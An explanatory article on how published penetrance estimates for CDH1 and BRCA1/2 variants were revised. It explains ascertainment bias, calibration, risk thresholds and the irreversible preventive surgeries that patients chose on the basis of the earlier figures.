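# Irreversible decisions based on risk estimates that were later revised: genetic penetrance and AI risk scores

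## Penetrance, risk scores and irreversible decisions

People who inherit a damaged copy of the gene CDH1 have a raised risk of stomach cancer. Early studies estimated the lifetime risk at up to 70% for men and 83% for women, so guidelines advised carriers to have the whole stomach removed, from as early as age 20 (Yen, 2025, *Redefining Risks in CDH1 Hereditary Diffuse Gastric Cancer*). By the time a larger analysis in 2024 estimated the risk of advanced stomach cancer at about 10%, healthy people had already had the operation.

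More than once since 1990, medical geneticists have estimated how often a gene variant leads to disease (its penetrance), patients and doctors have made irreversible decisions based on the estimate, and later research has changed it. People now also make such decisions using risk scores from machine-learned models. A risk score is a number that states or ranks a person's chance of an outcome, and it can come from a table, a formula or a trained model. A penetrance figure is about the simplest risk score, since it depends on little more than whether a person has the variant.

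### Penetrance and the people behind the number

Penetrance is the share of people with a given gene variant who develop the disease by a stated age. A carrier is anyone who has the variant, whether or not they are ill. Laboratories label a variant pathogenic when they judge it able to cause disease, but the label does not show how often it does so. When the evidence does not yet settle whether a variant causes disease, they call it a variant of uncertain significance. A change in a variant's label, for example from uncertain to benign, is called a reclassification. Recontact means telling people tested earlier that their result or its meaning has changed.

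To measure penetrance, researchers first have to find carriers. Ascertainment is the process by which people or families come into a study. Family studies usually start from an index case, the person who brought the family into the study and who is usually ill. Some studies look specifically for families with several patients, which can badly distort the estimate. Suppose a variant makes 20% of its carriers ill, and researchers enroll only families in which at least three of five carriers are ill. About 6% of families with five carriers would qualify by chance, and about 62% of the carriers in those families would be ill. The estimate could not fall below 60%, whatever the true penetrance, because the entry rule excludes every family in which fewer than three of the five carriers are ill. Statisticians can correct for an entry rule if they know what it was.

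That error is ascertainment bias, the form that selection bias takes in family studies. Selection bias arises when the people studied differ from those to whom the result is applied, and it can also push estimates in the opposite direction. Wright, West and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Pathogenicity, Penetrance, and Expressivity of Putative Disease-Causing Variants*, point out that large volunteer cohorts tend to underestimate penetrance because the people who join have the time and health to do so, which is called healthy-volunteer bias. Their own data came from UK Biobank, a research collection that recruited more than 500,000 people aged 37 to 73, so it could not include anyone whom a variant had killed before 37. Both family samples and volunteer cohorts may not resemble the target population, the people for whom a doctor will use the estimate.

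### Cumulative, remaining and relative risk

A carrier can receive several very different risk estimates, all of them correct. Cumulative risk is the chance of developing the disease by a given age. Remaining risk is the chance of developing it from her present age onward, if she does not already have it. Relative risk is a carrier's risk divided by that of a similar person without the variant.

Pathogenic variants in the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, but a carrier's remaining risk at a given age can be far below her lifetime risk. *Residual Ovarian Cancer Risk in BRCA Carriers May Inform Timing of Preventive Surgery* (Cipriano, 2026) reports a 55.0% lifetime risk of ovarian cancer for BRCA1 carriers, based on a cohort of 5,713 carriers. A BRCA1 carrier who reaches 75 without the disease has a remaining risk of 8.4%. A 30-year-old who delays having her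 ovaries removed until 50 has a 23.9% risk of developing it in the meantime. By a rough calculation from these figures, about 24 of 100 carriers fall ill before 50 and about 31 afterward, so the 76 still healthy at 50 have a remaining risk of around 40%, ignoring deaths from other causes.

According to *Questions About the BRCA1 and BRCA2 Gene Study and Breast Cancer* (1997), a background note from the US National Institutes of Health, women with one of three BRCA variants had a 56% chance of breast cancer by age 70, against 13% for women without them. For ovarian cancer, the figures were 16% and 1.6%. The relative risk was therefore about 4 for breast cancer and 10 for ovarian cancer. But among women with the variants, breast cancer was more than three times as likely as ovarian cancer, so a woman who heard only the relative risks would wrongly conclude that ovarian cancer was the more likely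 of the two.

### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is how well a score ranks people who have the outcome above those who do not. It is usually measured as the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. This probability is 50% for random scores and 100% for a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches observed risk. If a score is well calibrated, about 20% of the people told their risk is 20% have the outcome.

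A score can have either property without the other. Doubling every number in a well-calibrated score where nobody's risk exceeds 50% leaves the ranking unchanged but makes every estimate twice as high as it should be. Giving everyone the population average as their risk matches the observed rate overall but doesn't distinguish people at higher risk from those at lower risk.

*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine-learned scores in heart surgery, finds that studies of such models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) calls it the Achilles heel of predictive analytics. Poor calibration leads to systematic overtreatment or undertreatment, according to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), which recommends that developers assess discrimination,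 calibration and clinical utility, meaning whether people make better decisions on average with the model than without it.

In these terms, the main problem with the early CDH1 figures was calibration. Carriers do get stomach cancer more often than other people, so the revision changed their estimated risk but still ranked them above non-carriers. A clinic can use that ranking to decide whom to screen first, but someone deciding whether to have her stomach removed needs an accurate estimate of the risk.

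### What cannot be undone

A decision is irreversible when no later step can restore the options that existed before it. The clearest medical example is risk-reducing surgery, which removes a healthy organ to prevent disease in it. Yen describes the lifelong effects of stomach removal on nutrition and fertility as devastating for a patient with nearly a whole life ahead. Prospective parents also make an irreversible decision when they discard an embryo because of a genetic result, as does a hospital team when it withdraws life support because a patient's predicted chance of recovery is low. A better estimate a year later can help only future patients. By contrast, doctors can change a schedule of yearly scans whenever the estimate changes.

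Waiting can be irreversible too, because a cancer may appear in the meantime. *Surgical Outcomes After Risk-Reducing Mastectomy Among BRCA1 and BRCA2 Carriers* followed 1,208 women. Doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 112 of the 701 who kept their breasts and in 1 of the 507 who had them removed. The rate without surgery was about 1.6% a year, or roughly 15% over a decade if the rate holds steady. The women chose whether to have surgery, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but those differences seem unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

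The risk of being diagnosed with cancer is different from the risk of dying of it. Targeted Oncology (2026), reporting on a comparison of preventive mastectomy with surveillance, suggests that a woman weigh the physical and psychological harm of the operation against her chance of getting cancer, and does not treat surgery as clearly better for survival. The surveillance relied on high-quality MRI, which many health systems cannot offer. Surgery causes a certain and immediate loss, whereas waiting harms only some women, and a woman who waits can still have the operation next year if she remains healthy.

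### The risk threshold

The risk threshold is the level of risk above which acting is judged better than not acting. Decision analysis gives it a simple form. Let H be the harm of operating on someone who would never have fallen ill, and B the benefit of operating on someone who would have. If the probability of disease is p, surgery is the better choice when

p × B > (1 − p) × H,

which is the same as saying that p exceeds H / (H + B).

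If a CDH1 carrier considers an unnecessary stomach removal a quarter as bad as the cancer that a necessary one would prevent, her threshold for surgery is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. Revising her estimated risk from 70% to 10% therefore reverses her decision. Another carrier, who dreads the cancer more and considers an unnecessary operation only a tenth as bad, has a threshold of about 9%, so even the revised estimate narrowly favors surgery. A lower estimate therefore does not by itself make an earlier operation a mistake. An error also doesn't change the decision if the estimate stays on the same side of the threshold. A woman with a threshold of 20% would make the same choice at a risk of 85% as at 56%.

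B also depends on the alternative to surgery. If regular examinations would catch most cancers while they are still curable, surgery adds less and the threshold rises. H and B also depend partly on the patient's preferences. In *Preferences of BRCA mutation carriers for attributes of risk-reducing surgical options*, an experiment in which carriers chose between hypothetical treatment plans, BRCA2 carriers aged 40 and older favored removal of the ovaries at 40, 45 and 50 about equally, so no single threshold would suit all of them.

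### How strongly results steer surgery

All this matters more because the evidence suggests that patients and surgeons often treat a genetic result as decisive, rather than as one consideration among many. *Earlier genetic testing predicts bilateral mastectomy in young BRCA carriers* (Painter, 2026) summarizes a JAMA Network Open study that used records from 109 institutions on five continents. The study covered 4,715 women with pathogenic or likely pathogenic BRCA variants who had surgery for breast cancer diagnosed at age 40 or younger between 2000 and 2020. Surgery on the diseased breast was treatment, while removing the healthy breast was meant to reduce risk.

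Over the two decades, the share of women who had both breasts removed rose from 8% to 44%. The strongest predictor was whether a woman knew her BRCA result by the time of diagnosis. Of the women who had a result before diagnosis, 57% had a double mastectomy, compared with 38.5% of those who had the test within six months of diagnosis and 5% of the rest. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of a double mastectomy were about 21 times as high for women who had the test before diagnosis as for those who had it later, and about 7 times as high for those who had it around the time of diagnosis. Odds ratios this large can make the difference in shares sound bigger than it is.

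The study's design accounts for part of this gap. It counted only surgery that formed part of the primary treatment, and a woman who learned her result after her first operation could not have used it to choose that operation. Women who seek testing while healthy may also come from families with many cancers and lean toward surgery anyway. Painter notes that the records could not capture considerations such as insurance or plans for children. Factors other than the test result clearly mattered too, since among women who knew their status within six months of diagnosis, 66.4% in North America had both breasts removed, compared with 26.1% in Asia and Africa.

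Other hospital data show a similar pattern. In *Chemotherapy receipt in affected BRCA1/2 and PALB2 carriers with operable breast cancer*, 76% of carriers who did not know their result at the time of surgery kept the breast, compared with 28.6% of those who did. Surgical choices also differ with the reported level of risk. *Risk Tier, Variant Certainty, and Real-World Care Patterns in Breast Cancer Patients* found that 62.6% of patients with pathogenic variants in high-penetrance genes had a double mastectomy, compared with 17.5% of those with pathogenic variants in moderate- or low-penetrance genes and 9.9% of those with variants of uncertain significance. If a gene is assigned to the wrong risk tier, many of these operations would be based on that error.

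### Why an estimate changes

A published risk can fall because the first estimate was wrong, because it was right for a different population, or because researchers changed what they counted as the disease.

Some estimates were never accurate for anyone. Wright and colleagues, for instance, refuted an earlier claim that variants in the gene RNF135 cause developmental disorders. Such errors were once common. *The effect of ascertainment on penetrance estimates for rare variants* cites data from ExAC, a large collection of DNA sequences, in which people from the general population carried an average of 53 variants that researchers had thought sufficient to cause an inherited disease. Most of those variants were too widespread to plausibly cause one.

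A risk estimate may be accurate for the people in the original study but not for a different population. One variant in the gene HNF4A causes a form of diabetes that begins early in life. Among patients and relatives whom doctors had referred for suspected inherited diabetes, its penetrance by age 40 appeared to be up to 75%. In UK Biobank, Wright and colleagues put the minimum at under 10%. They argue that the variant may well explain diabetes in someone who already has it, but that finding it by chance in a healthy person would predict very little. *Incomplete Penetrance and Variable Expressivity* therefore calls for estimates of a variant's maximum and minimum effects across different kinds of study.

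Researchers cannot always tell these two explanations apart. Roberts, Ranola and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of CDH1 Penetrance Estimates in Clinically Ascertained Families*, estimated the risk of stomach cancer for male CDH1 carriers at 64% in families with three or more cases and 27% in families with two or fewer. The families with more cases may share other genes or exposures that raise the risk, in which case 64% is right for them. But sorting families by their number of cases would produce some gap even if every carrier had the same risk, just as the entry rule did in the five-carrier example above. Roberts and colleagues say their study could not determine which explanation was correct.

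A risk estimate can change because researchers count a different outcome, even if nothing changes for carriers. In the 2024 CDH1 analysis, the risk for men was 10.3% for advanced stomach cancer alone and 19.1% when the earliest stage was included. Gallanis, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Adolescents and young adults with germline CDH1 variants*, report that pathologists found tiny early-stage lesions in 62 of 67 stomachs removed from young carriers without symptoms. If such lesions count, nearly every carrier has the disease. Comparing an old figure for all stomach cancer with a new one for advanced cancer alone will therefore overstate the fall in estimated risk.

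For a carrier who has already had surgery, the meaning of the new figure depends partly on why the estimate was revised. In the 2024 analysis, carriers with three or more affected parents, siblings or children still had a risk of about 38% by age 80. A carrier with no family history of stomach cancer, whose variant was found on a broad gene panel, probably never had a risk close to 70%.

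## 1990–1996: The first BRCA risk estimates

Geneticists estimated the cancer risk from BRCA1 before anyone had isolated the gene. From 1990 to 1994 they knew only that, in certain families, some part of the long arm of chromosome 17 was inherited along with breast and ovarian cancer. They could identify carriers only in the families they had collected to locate the gene, so the first penetrance estimates came from those families.

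### Why geneticists collected families with many cancers

A mother has two copies of chromosome 17 and passes one to each child, usually a mix of segments from both. Segments that lie close together tend to be inherited together. Researchers use this fact to locate unknown genes, a method called linkage analysis. They follow markers, which are places where DNA varies between people, and look for one that tends to be inherited along with the disease.

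Suppose a mother carries a harmful variant, and researchers know which of her two copies of a region is the suspect one. By chance, each ill daughter would have that copy half the time. If the variant lies in the region and causes all the family's cancers, every ill daughter must have it. Each ill daughter who has the copy therefore doubles the odds in favor of the region, and ten of them multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The LOD score is the base-10 logarithm of this ratio, so ten such daughters give a score of about 3, the traditional threshold for accepting a location (Lander and Schork, 1994, *Genetic Dissection of Complex Traits*). A family with only two ill sisters can contribute a factor of two at best.

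In real families, a woman without the variant can get breast cancer anyway, and her markers then count as evidence against the correct location. Early cancers are less likely to cause this problem. *Genetic Linkage Analysis in Familial Breast and Ovarian Cancer* (Easton, Bishop and colleagues, 1993) used a model in which breast cancer was roughly 80 times as likely in a carrier as in a non-carrier before age 30, but less than six times as likely when the women were in their sixties. Lander and Schork write that geneticists "try to stack the deck in their favor" by restricting a study to early-onset cases, or to patients with several ill relatives.

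Restricting the analysis to families with early-onset cancer helped locate BRCA1. *The genetics of breast cancer risk in the post-genome era* notes that the 1990 study that first placed the gene on chromosome 17 used only 23 families. All the families together gave a LOD score of 2.35, while those in which cancer had appeared before age 46 gave 5.98.

Easton and colleagues then pooled 214 families from 13 research groups, almost every family in the world with suitable marker data. Two groups found their families by matching genealogies to cancer registries, and most of the others relied on physicians. All but three families had at least two breast cancers, 58% had four or more cases, and 36% had three or more before age 45. The families with the most cases supplied most of the evidence. Among families with breast cancer only, the 98 with three or fewer cases before 60 had a combined LOD score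 of 0.36, while the 17 with six or more reached 2.72, about 40 times as much evidence per family. The 57 families that also included ovarian cancer had a combined score of 20.79.

### How linkage data yield a penetrance estimate

Researchers cannot calculate a LOD score for a disease like this without assuming a penetrance. A healthy woman of 65 with the suspect copy is strong evidence against the proposed location if nearly all carriers fall ill by 60, but only weak evidence if half of carriers never fall ill. Easton and colleagues began with a model that other researchers had derived from the families of more than 4,500 breast cancer patients and a matched comparison group. In that model, 67% of carriers and 5% of other women developed breast cancer by 70. Easton and colleagues then varied the carriers' risk at each age and took the risks that gave the highest LOD score as their estimate.

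The score they maximized was

LOD = log₁₀ [ P(markers | who is ill, gene near the markers) / P(markers | who is ill, gene elsewhere) ].

Both probabilities concern only the relatives' markers, given which relatives fell ill and at what age. The estimated penetrance rises when researchers find few carriers among the relatives who stayed healthy, not simply because a family has many cases, such as five ill sisters.

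A simplified calculation shows how this works. A patient's sister has an even chance of having inherited the same variant. Let f be the share of carriers who fall ill by the age she has reached, and q the share of non-carriers who do. If she is still healthy, the probability that she is a carrier is

(1 − f) / [(1 − f) + (1 − q)].

With q at 4%, the expected share of carriers among healthy relatives is 34% if the penetrance is 50%, and 16% if it is 82%. Easton and colleagues could determine the carrier status of 32 healthy women over 60 who were close relatives of patients. About 11 of them would be expected to be carriers if the penetrance were 50%, and about 5 if it were 82%, but only 2 were. Among relatives under 40, most of whom would still be healthy whatever the penetrance, 50 of 99 were carriers, about the half expected by chance.

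The comparison is persuasive but rests on few people. Of the 2,260 people whose markers the 13 groups had tested, only 32 were healthy older women whose carrier status was clear. The count also has a selection problem, because it covered only families that appeared to be linked to chromosome 17. For families without ovarian cancer, this meant a LOD score above 1. A healthy older carrier lowers her family's score, so families with such women were less likely to qualify. The full LOD analysis did not have this cutoff.

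### The estimates of 1993 to 1995

Across all the families, Easton and colleagues estimated that 59% of carriers developed breast or ovarian cancer by age 50 and 82% by age 70. The 95% confidence interval for the estimate at age 70, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, was 64% to 91%.

That interval includes the 67% risk in their original model, and the two models' LOD scores were close. In the families with ovarian cancer, the original model scored 21.32. Multiplying the carriers' cancer rates by 1.54, which increased the risk by age 70 to 82%, raised the score to 22.14. The observed markers were about seven times as probable under the higher risk. Easton and colleagues called the improvement marginally significant. A reader in 1993 could reasonably have concluded that most carriers in these families got cancer, but not that the risk was above 80%.

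In March 1994 Ford, Easton, Bishop, Narod and Goldgar, working in the same international consortium, published *Risks of cancer in BRCA1-mutation carriers*. They put carriers' risk by age 70 at 87% for breast cancer (interval 72% to 95%) and 44% for ovarian cancer (interval 28% to 56%).

Easton, Ford and Bishop (1995), in *Breast and ovarian cancer incidence in BRCA1-mutation carriers*, estimated an 85% risk of breast cancer by age 70. Their estimates for younger ages make that figure look less reliable. They put the risk at 51% by 50 and 54% by 60, so it rises by 3 percentage points in one decade and 31 in the next. Taken literally, these figures mean that a carrier who reached 60 without breast cancer had a 67% chance of getting it before 70. More likely, the families included too few carriers in their sixties to estimate the risk at that age well. Even the estimate for age 60 had a confidence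 interval of 27% to 71%.

The 1995 study also found significant evidence that risk differed between families. A model with two kinds of BRCA1 variant fitted the data much better than a model with a single average risk. In the two-variant model, 71% of variants carried a 62% risk of breast cancer and an 11% risk of ovarian cancer by age 60. The rest carried a 39% risk of breast cancer and a 42% risk of ovarian cancer. Assuming the same risk in every family gave an estimate of 30% for ovarian cancer.

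The difference matters most for the decision to remove the ovaries. A woman who would choose surgery if her risk were above 20% would have it based on the single figure of 30%. If the two-variant model is right, about seven in ten carriers have a risk of only 11%, and the rest have a risk of 42%. But Easton and colleagues inferred the two groups from the pattern of cancers in families, and a counselor could not have told a particular woman which group she was in.

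The method gave a similar result for BRCA2. In *Genetic heterogeneity and penetrance analysis of the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes*, Ford, Easton and colleagues (1998) studied families with at least four cases of breast cancer each and estimated that carriers had an 84% risk of breast cancer by age 70, with a confidence interval of 43% to 95%.

The same consortium, with the same core of researchers, produced all four estimates between 82% and 87%, so they were not independent replications. The 1993 study had already included almost all the known families with chromosome 17 data, so the next two BRCA1 studies must have drawn largely on the same families. The agreement between the estimates suggests that the result was stable for families of this kind, but it could not show whether the figure held for carriers in other families.

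### How recruitment inflates a simple count

The researchers did more than count ill carriers in these families, which they had picked for having many cancers. *The effect of ascertainment on penetrance estimates for rare variants* simulates the result of such a simple count, and the smallest version of its model can be worked out by hand.

In a set of hypothetical families, each has two siblings and one parent who carries a rare variant. Each sibling has a 50% chance of inheriting it, the true penetrance is 50%, and the disease has no other cause. Each sibling therefore has a 1/4 chance of being an ill carrier, a 1/4 chance of being a healthy carrier and a 1/2 chance of being a non-carrier. On average, neither sibling is ill in nine out of 16 such families, so a study would never find those nine. The other seven are of three types.

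The simulations assume that the probability of recruiting a family is

c(rᵏ + t), if r is at least 1, and zero otherwise.

Here r is the number of siblings who are ill carriers, t is the number who are ill for any reason, and c is a scaling constant. The exponent k sets how strongly recruiters favor families with several ill carriers. In this example only carriers fall ill, so t equals r. With k = 1 the expression becomes 2cr, so a family with two ill carriers is twice as likely to enter the study as a family with one.

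| Siblings | Families out of 16 | Relative chance of recruitment, k = 1 | Relative chance of recruitment, k = 2 | Share of carriers who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ill carrier, one non-carrier | 4 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| One ill carrier, one healthy carrier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Two ill carriers | 1 | 4 | 6 | 100% |

Multiplying the number of families by their chance of recruitment at k = 1 gives 8, 4 and 4. In half the recruited families, then, only the index case carries the variant. In a quarter both siblings carry it and one is ill, and in the last quarter both are ill. The average share of carriers who are ill is

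½ × 100% + ¼ × 50% + ¼ × 100% = 87.5%.

The true figure is 50%. The inflated figure is close to the published BRCA1 estimates only by coincidence. An uncorrected count from two-sibling families is high at almost any true penetrance, and in the simulations it stays above 70% even when the true penetrance is 5%.

The standard correction is to leave out the index case, who had to be ill for the family to enter the study. Half the families then contribute no data, because they have no other carrier. In the remaining families the second carrier is healthy as often as ill, so the estimate returns to 50%.

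This correction is accurate only when k = 1. If recruiters favor families with several ill members more strongly, so that k = 2, the products in the table become 8, 4 and 6. After researchers drop the index cases, 6 of every 10 remaining carriers are ill, so the corrected estimate is 60%, which is too high. At lower values of k, the corrected estimate is too low: 43% at k = 0 and 38% at k = −1. A research group that recruits through physicians, and hears first about the most striking families, has no obvious way to find out its value of k.

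Small samples are a separate problem. With ten families and k = 1, the corrected estimate is right on average, but in about 40% of simulated studies it is above 70% or below 30%. Only about five of the ten families have a second carrier, so the estimate varies like the share of heads in five coin tosses. Five tosses give at most one head or at least four 37.5% of the time. The estimate still varies appreciably with 50 families.

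### What the linkage studies corrected for

The BRCA linkage studies avoided the simple counting error by conditioning on everyone's disease status. This allowed for researchers having chosen the families for their cancers, without requiring them to know k. Easton and colleagues stated in 1993 that their method avoided bias from selecting families with multiple cases. In the later simulations, penetrance estimates made by maximizing a LOD score hardly changed with k, which supports their claim. Simple ascertainment bias therefore cannot by itself account for figures above 80%.

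However, Vieland and Hodge (1996) proved in *The problem of ascertainment for linkage analysis* that this correction is not exact when the part of a family that researchers record depends on which members first brought it to their attention. Researchers usually start from a patient and work outward through her relatives, so the recorded family tree depends on that patient. Vieland and Hodge concluded that virtually all linkage studies collected families this way and that no correct formula was available for the resulting data. They did not calculate the size of the bias, but said it might often be small. The two-sibling simulations cannot measure it because every simulated family has the same fixed shape.

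A small sample can also bias a LOD-based estimate upward when the true penetrance is low. With 20 two-sibling families and a true penetrance of 5%, the average estimate was 16.5%, about three times the true value. This bias matters little for BRCA1, because the true risk in the linkage families was clearly high.

Conditioning also makes estimates less precise because it discards the information in the number of ill relatives, as *Homeobox B13 G84E Mutation and Prostate Cancer Risk* explains for a prostate cancer gene. This probably contributed to the wide interval for BRCA2, whose penetrance Ford and colleagues estimated only from the families in their study that had BRCA2 variants.

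Corrections of this kind do not change which carriers a study observes. According to *Influence of family history on penetrance of hereditary cancers*, selecting families with several patients also favors families in which the variant carries a higher risk. In 1993, Easton and colleagues wrote that some BRCA1 variants might confer much lower risks, and that such variants would rarely produce the heavily affected families that supplied most of their evidence. They doubted that these variants explained much familial breast cancer, because the smaller families showed no sign of linkage to the gene. But that argument concerns families with at least two or three patients. A variant that seldom caused cancer could be fairly common among women whose families geneticists had never studied.

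### From research estimate to advice on surgery

In 1993 Easton and colleagues wrote that the high lifetime risk had immediate implications for genetic counseling. They considered counseling based on chromosome 17 markers suitable for families whose cancers were very likely linked to the gene, especially those with both breast and ovarian cancer, but not for the much larger group of women with only two or three affected relatives.

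At the time, counselors could not test a woman for a BRCA1 variant on her own. They had to compare her genetic markers with those of several relatives who had cancer. Anyone who received a result therefore came from the same kind of family as the women in the study, so the study population roughly matched the people being tested.

Researchers isolated BRCA1 in 1994 and BRCA2 in 1995. Laboratories could then test a woman for variants directly, even if her relatives had never given a blood sample. *Predisposition Testing for Inherited Breast Cancer*, an article for clinicians from those years, predicted that predictive testing would become part of the medical care of high-risk women within a few years. The test was available to women whom the linkage studies had never covered, but for several years the main risk estimates they could be given came from those studies.

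The early risk estimates came from families with cancer in several generations, but not every account said so. Public information for American women in 1997 included this qualification, and gave the estimates as about 85% for breast cancer and 44% for ovarian cancer. In a 1994 article for scientists, Lander and Schork gave the risk of breast cancer for "a woman carrying a mutation at the BRCA1 locus" as 37% by age 40, 66% by 55 and 85% by 80, without mentioning her family history. They warned in the same article that researchers can greatly overstate penetrance when they preferentially include ill people. In 2006, *Analysis of cancer risk and BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutation prevalence* described the original expectation as a lifetime risk above 80% for carriers of these variants in general.

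An 85% risk can make surgery seem the obvious choice. Under the threshold rule, a woman with that risk should decline a preventive mastectomy only if the harm of an unnecessary operation is more than 5.7 times the benefit of a necessary one (0.85 / 0.15). Few women would judge the ratio to be that high unless they expected screening to catch a cancer in time. Some carriers had their breasts or ovaries removed because they and their doctors regarded the risk as extremely high.

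The early risk estimates were a fair reading of the evidence for a woman from a family like those in the linkage studies, but nobody yet had a good estimate for a carrier with one ill aunt. Easton and colleagues had described their 1993 figures as useful in the interim, and expected population studies to produce better ones once someone had isolated the gene. Testing reached patients while those studies were still getting started.

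## 1997–2008: Lower BRCA estimates and the dispute over them

The first large estimate of BRCA risk from outside the linkage families came from Jewish volunteers in the Washington, D.C., area. More than 2% of Ashkenazi Jews, whose ancestors lived in central and eastern Europe, carry one of three variants, two in BRCA1 and one in BRCA2. That is roughly ten times the carrier rate in the general population, so a laboratory can find a useful number of carriers by testing ordinary volunteers for just those three variants. Researchers tested 5,318 men and women and found 120 carriers. In 1997 they estimated that female carriers had a 56% risk of breast cancer by age 70 (95% confidence interval 40% to 73%), the figure the National Institutes of Health gave in its background note. The linkage studies had put the risk for BRCA1 carriers at 85% to 87%.

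Most estimates over the next decade were also lower than the linkage figures. Researchers disagreed about whether the earlier figures were wrong or the new ones applied to different women.

### The kin-cohort method

The 120 carriers included men and young women, so the researchers could not use the carriers' own health to estimate how many women fall ill by 70. They used the health of the volunteers' relatives instead, an approach called the kin-cohort method. It needs no blood samples from the relatives, because a carrier's mother, sister or daughter has about an even chance of carrying the same variant.

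Let R₁ be the share of carriers' close female relatives who have had breast cancer by a given age, and R₀ the share among non-carriers' relatives. If f is the penetrance, then

R₁ = ½f + ½R₀, and therefore f = 2R₁ − R₀.

In the Washington study, women without the variants had a 13% risk by age 70. A 56% estimate for carriers therefore corresponds to a rate of about 34.5% among their relatives, since 2 × 34.5 − 13 = 56.

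Doubling R₁ also doubles any error in it. If volunteers with a variant reported 5 percentage points too much cancer among their relatives, the estimate for carriers would be 10 points too high. People with cancer in the family may also be more willing to join the study. If that raised the cancer rate among both groups of relatives by 5 points, the estimate would also rise by 5 points. The researchers warned that 56% might be too high. But volunteers did not have to be ill to take part, which removed the largest difference between earlier study families and carriers in general.

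### Estimates from unselected patients

In most populations, carriers are too rare to find this way. Researchers instead tested breast or ovarian cancer patients regardless of family history and counted cancers among the relatives of those who had a variant. Even this approach found few carriers. A British team found 23 among 1,443 breast cancer patients and estimated that BRCA1 carriers had a 47% risk of breast cancer by age 70, but the estimate was very imprecise, with an interval of 5% to 82%.

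In 2003 an international group pooled 22 studies of this kind, covering 8,139 patients, of whom 500 were carriers. For each family, the group calculated the probability of the relatives' cancers given that the patient was a carrier with cancer, so the patient's own cancer did not count as evidence of high penetrance. The group estimated the risk of breast cancer by age 70 at 65% for BRCA1 carriers (interval 44% to 78%) and 45% for BRCA2 carriers (31% to 56%). For ovarian cancer the estimates were 39% and 11%.

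The estimate for BRCA1 depended heavily on the index case. In families found through a woman who developed breast cancer before age 35, carriers had an 87% risk of breast cancer by age 70, the same as one of the linkage estimates. In families found through a woman who developed breast cancer later, the risk was 61%. Both intervals were wide, but the difference was statistically significant.

Later estimates were lower still for BRCA1. In 2006, a study of 1,948 US families put the risk of breast cancer by age 70 at 46% for BRCA1 carriers and 43% for BRCA2 carriers, although most of the families came from clinics for people at high risk. A 2007 meta-analysis of ten studies estimated the risks at 57% and 49%. The researchers compared the studies' populations, variant types, designs and statistical methods, but found that none systematically explained why the results differed.

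### Why unselected patients still inflate the estimate

In 2002 the statistician Colin Begg showed, in *On the use of familial aggregation in population-based case probands*, that choosing patients without regard to family history solves the problem of ascertainment only if all carriers have the same risk. Carriers with cancer are more likely than other carriers to have additional risk factors, such as other genes, and their relatives tend to share them.

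Suppose half of all carriers have a 20% risk of breast cancer and half have an 80% risk, and that sisters who carry the variant always have the same level of risk. The average penetrance is 50%. Of 200 carriers, 100 from each group, 20 low-risk and 80 high-risk women fall ill. A researcher who recruits patients therefore draws 80% of them from the high-risk group. The risk of their carrier sisters is

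0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%.

This calculation already leaves out the index cases, so the standard correction for ascertainment doesn't change it. In general, the estimate exceeds the true average risk by the variance of the risk divided by its mean, which here is 0.09 / 0.5, or 18 percentage points. The excess disappears if every carrier has the same risk.

Stricter selection raises the figure further. Among carriers with two carrier sisters who both fell ill, 16 out of 17 belong to the high-risk group, and their average risk is 76%. Among those with three ill carrier sisters, the average is 79%. A single population of carriers can therefore yield estimates of 50%, 68%, 76% or 79%, depending on whom researchers study, even if they make no statistical mistakes.

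Begg reviewed eight published population-based studies and found that all but one of the family-based studies had identified families through patients. He concluded that their estimates must be too high if anything besides the BRCA variant influences risk. If so, a carrier with a strong family history probably also has a much higher risk than one without.

### Testing whether carriers differ

If carriers differ in risk, women who develop cancer in both breasts should tend to come from higher-risk families than women who develop it in one. Begg, Haile and colleagues tested this prediction in *Variation of Breast Cancer Risk Among BRCA1/2 Carriers* (2008), using patients from cancer registries in Denmark and four parts of the United States. All had their first breast cancer before 55. Carriers made up 73 of the 1,394 women with cancer in one breast and 108 of the 704 with separate cancers in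 both. Of the carriers' 598 close female relatives, 103 had had breast cancer.

Begg and colleagues used the kin-cohort method to estimate the average risk by age 70. The estimate was 40% (interval 26% to 58%) based on relatives of carriers with cancer in one breast, and 51% (36% to 69%) based on relatives of carriers with cancer in both. Begg had predicted a difference in this direction, but among carrier families alone it could easily have arisen by chance.

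Two other results gave stronger support. Relatives' risk was higher when the patient was diagnosed younger. Their risk by age 70 was 52% if the patient was diagnosed before 35 and 36% if she was diagnosed at 45 or later. Risk also varied between families more than chance could readily explain, even after adjustment for the patient's age at diagnosis, whether she had one cancer or two, and the variant's position in the gene.

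Begg and colleagues estimated how widely the families varied. They assumed that each family multiplies the average cancer rate by its own factor, and that the logarithms of these factors follow a bell curve. The estimated variance was 0.90, for a standard deviation of about 0.95. A family at the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so its cancer rate is e^(1.645 × 0.95), or about 4.8 times, the typical rate. A 40% risk corresponds to a total hazard of −ln(0.6), or 0.51, over the years to age 70. Multiplying this by 4.8 and converting it back gives

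1 − e^(−0.51 × 4.8) ≈ 91%.

Begg and colleagues reported 92%. At the 5th percentile, where the rate is 4.8 times lower than typical, the same calculation gives about 10%, close to the risk for women in general.

The exact percentiles are less certain than the finding that families differ, because they depend on the assumed bell curve and on a variance estimated from 181 families. Other genes also may not fully explain the differences between families. For example, the odds of breast cancer were more than three times as high for carriers with BRCA2 variants outside a central region of the gene as for carriers with variants inside it.

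Even the 40% average may be too high for carriers in general, because it is based on patients' relatives. Begg and colleagues suggested that a carrier found at random, with no breast cancer in her family, might have a lower risk.

### The average carrier and the tested family

In a 2003 article, the researchers who pooled the 22 studies agreed with Begg that estimates from affected families exceed the average for all carriers, but they disputed how much this mattered for patients. Few carriers ever had a test. Almost everyone who did have one came from a family with several cancers, and testing usually required at least one affected relative. If other inherited factors had raised the risk in those families, the women tested had probably inherited some of them too, and an estimate that left out the effect of those factors would be too low for those women.

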